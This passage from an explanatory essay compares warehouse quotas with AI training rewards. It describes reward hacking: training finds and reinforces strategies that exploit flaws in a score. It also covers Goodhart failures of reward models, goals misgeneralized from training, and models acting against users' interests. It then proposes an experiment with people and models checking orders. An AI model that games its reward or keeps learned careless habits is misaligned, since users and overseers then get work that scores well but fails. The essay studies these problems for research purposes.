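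AI developers could ask the people who use the system or are affected by it. Stanczak and colleagues argue that borrowing norms and laws from society won't be enough, because uncertainty about what people want will remain, and that a wider range of people should help shape what models do. The warehouse evidence supports this wider participation, since a picker often knows better than an engineer which shelves need a stool.

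### Choices, dispositions and the number of attempts

A quota mostly changes what a person chooses to do, so when Amazon suspended write-ups in 2020, a picker who knew how to lift safely could start doing so the same day. Training instead changes a model's dispositions, and the behavior it learned from a faulty reward remains after a developer removes that reward.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that the contrast between managing people and programming AI is smaller than it looks. Employers use incentives because they have little power to change a worker's nature, such as a dislike of hard work. But parents and managers do instill goals, and programmers often have to work around old software. A picker who has hurried for years may also keep hurrying out of habit after the quota ends. The difference is one of degree, though probably a large one.

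Designers can change an AI system's dispositions but can't choose them exactly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI agent's goals as generalizations from its training data, rewards, instructions and environment. Even a correct reward may therefore produce the wrong goal, if that goal would have earned the same reward in training as the right one. This makes the account in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) too simple for current language models. That paper held that people have their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designer knowing something the system doesn't, so a designer who could describe the correct reward could simply program it in.

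Training also samples far more strategies than a person can try. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score. A picker who tries 20 ways of working has about a 0.2 percent chance of finding such an exploit. A training run that samples 100,000 answers will almost certainly include one, and training will then make it more common.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how large the score's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law is very weak if the gap between measure and goal follows a bell curve. If extreme gaps are common enough compared with extreme successes, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the highest scores. A barcode scanner leaves little room for extreme errors, because a worker usually needs a real item to record a false pick. A reward model that reads text has no such physical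 check, so warehouse experience may understate how badly an AI proxy can fail.

Unlike warehouse managers, AI developers can run the same system thousands of times, inspect its internal workings and return to an earlier copy if training goes wrong. A manager can't undo a picker's shoulder injury that way. But returning to an earlier copy doesn't undo harm the system has already caused outside the laboratory, and developers can only correct problems they notice.

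### An experiment with people and models

Researchers could test the shared mathematics by giving people and language models the same work. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) is a partial precedent, since it observed how language models acted when their interests conflicted with the user's. A test of the warehouse lessons would also have to vary the reward during training.

The task could be checking orders on a screen. The score counts orders per hour, and the researchers secretly plant a wrong label in one order out of 50 to see how many get through. They randomly assign people, and separately trained copies of one model, to these conditions:

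| Condition | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| No reward for speed | Most wrong labels caught |
| Reward for speed | More orders, more wrong labels missed |
| Reward for speed, with labels that also help to find the item | Little or no loss of care |
| Rewards for speed and neat notes | Labels still missed, perhaps more often |
| Rewards for speed and for labels caught | Fewer labels missed, other unmeasured work suffers |
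| Reward for speed, with a fixed penalty per missed label | More labels missed when the reward for speed doubles |
| Reward for speed, with software that requires a label check | No increase when the reward for speed doubles |

At the end, the researchers would remove the rewards and ask both the people and the models to work carefully. If training changes dispositions more than a quota does, the people should quickly become careful again, while the models should remain careless until someone retrains them. If the instruction alone made the models careful again, training and quotas would differ less than they seem to.

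Wang and Huang argue that AI agents suit such experiments because researchers can set their rewards and budgets exactly and repeat their behavior. But 10,000 orders from one trained copy all come from a single training run, so researchers would need many separately trained copies. Wang and Huang also propose testing the theory by checking whether a system divides its effort consistently as budgets and costs change. If it doesn't, no fixed set of priorities explains its behavior, and their formula doesn't apply.

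The claims about organizations need other evidence. To test whether developers adapt to benchmarks, researchers could compare models' scores on public questions with their scores on new, equally difficult questions that no developer has seen. A larger gap on the most closely watched benchmarks would support the claim that developers adapt. An outside body could also record each internal finding of harm and what the company's leaders decided, before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. These records would have to take the place of an experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign companies to ignore warnings.
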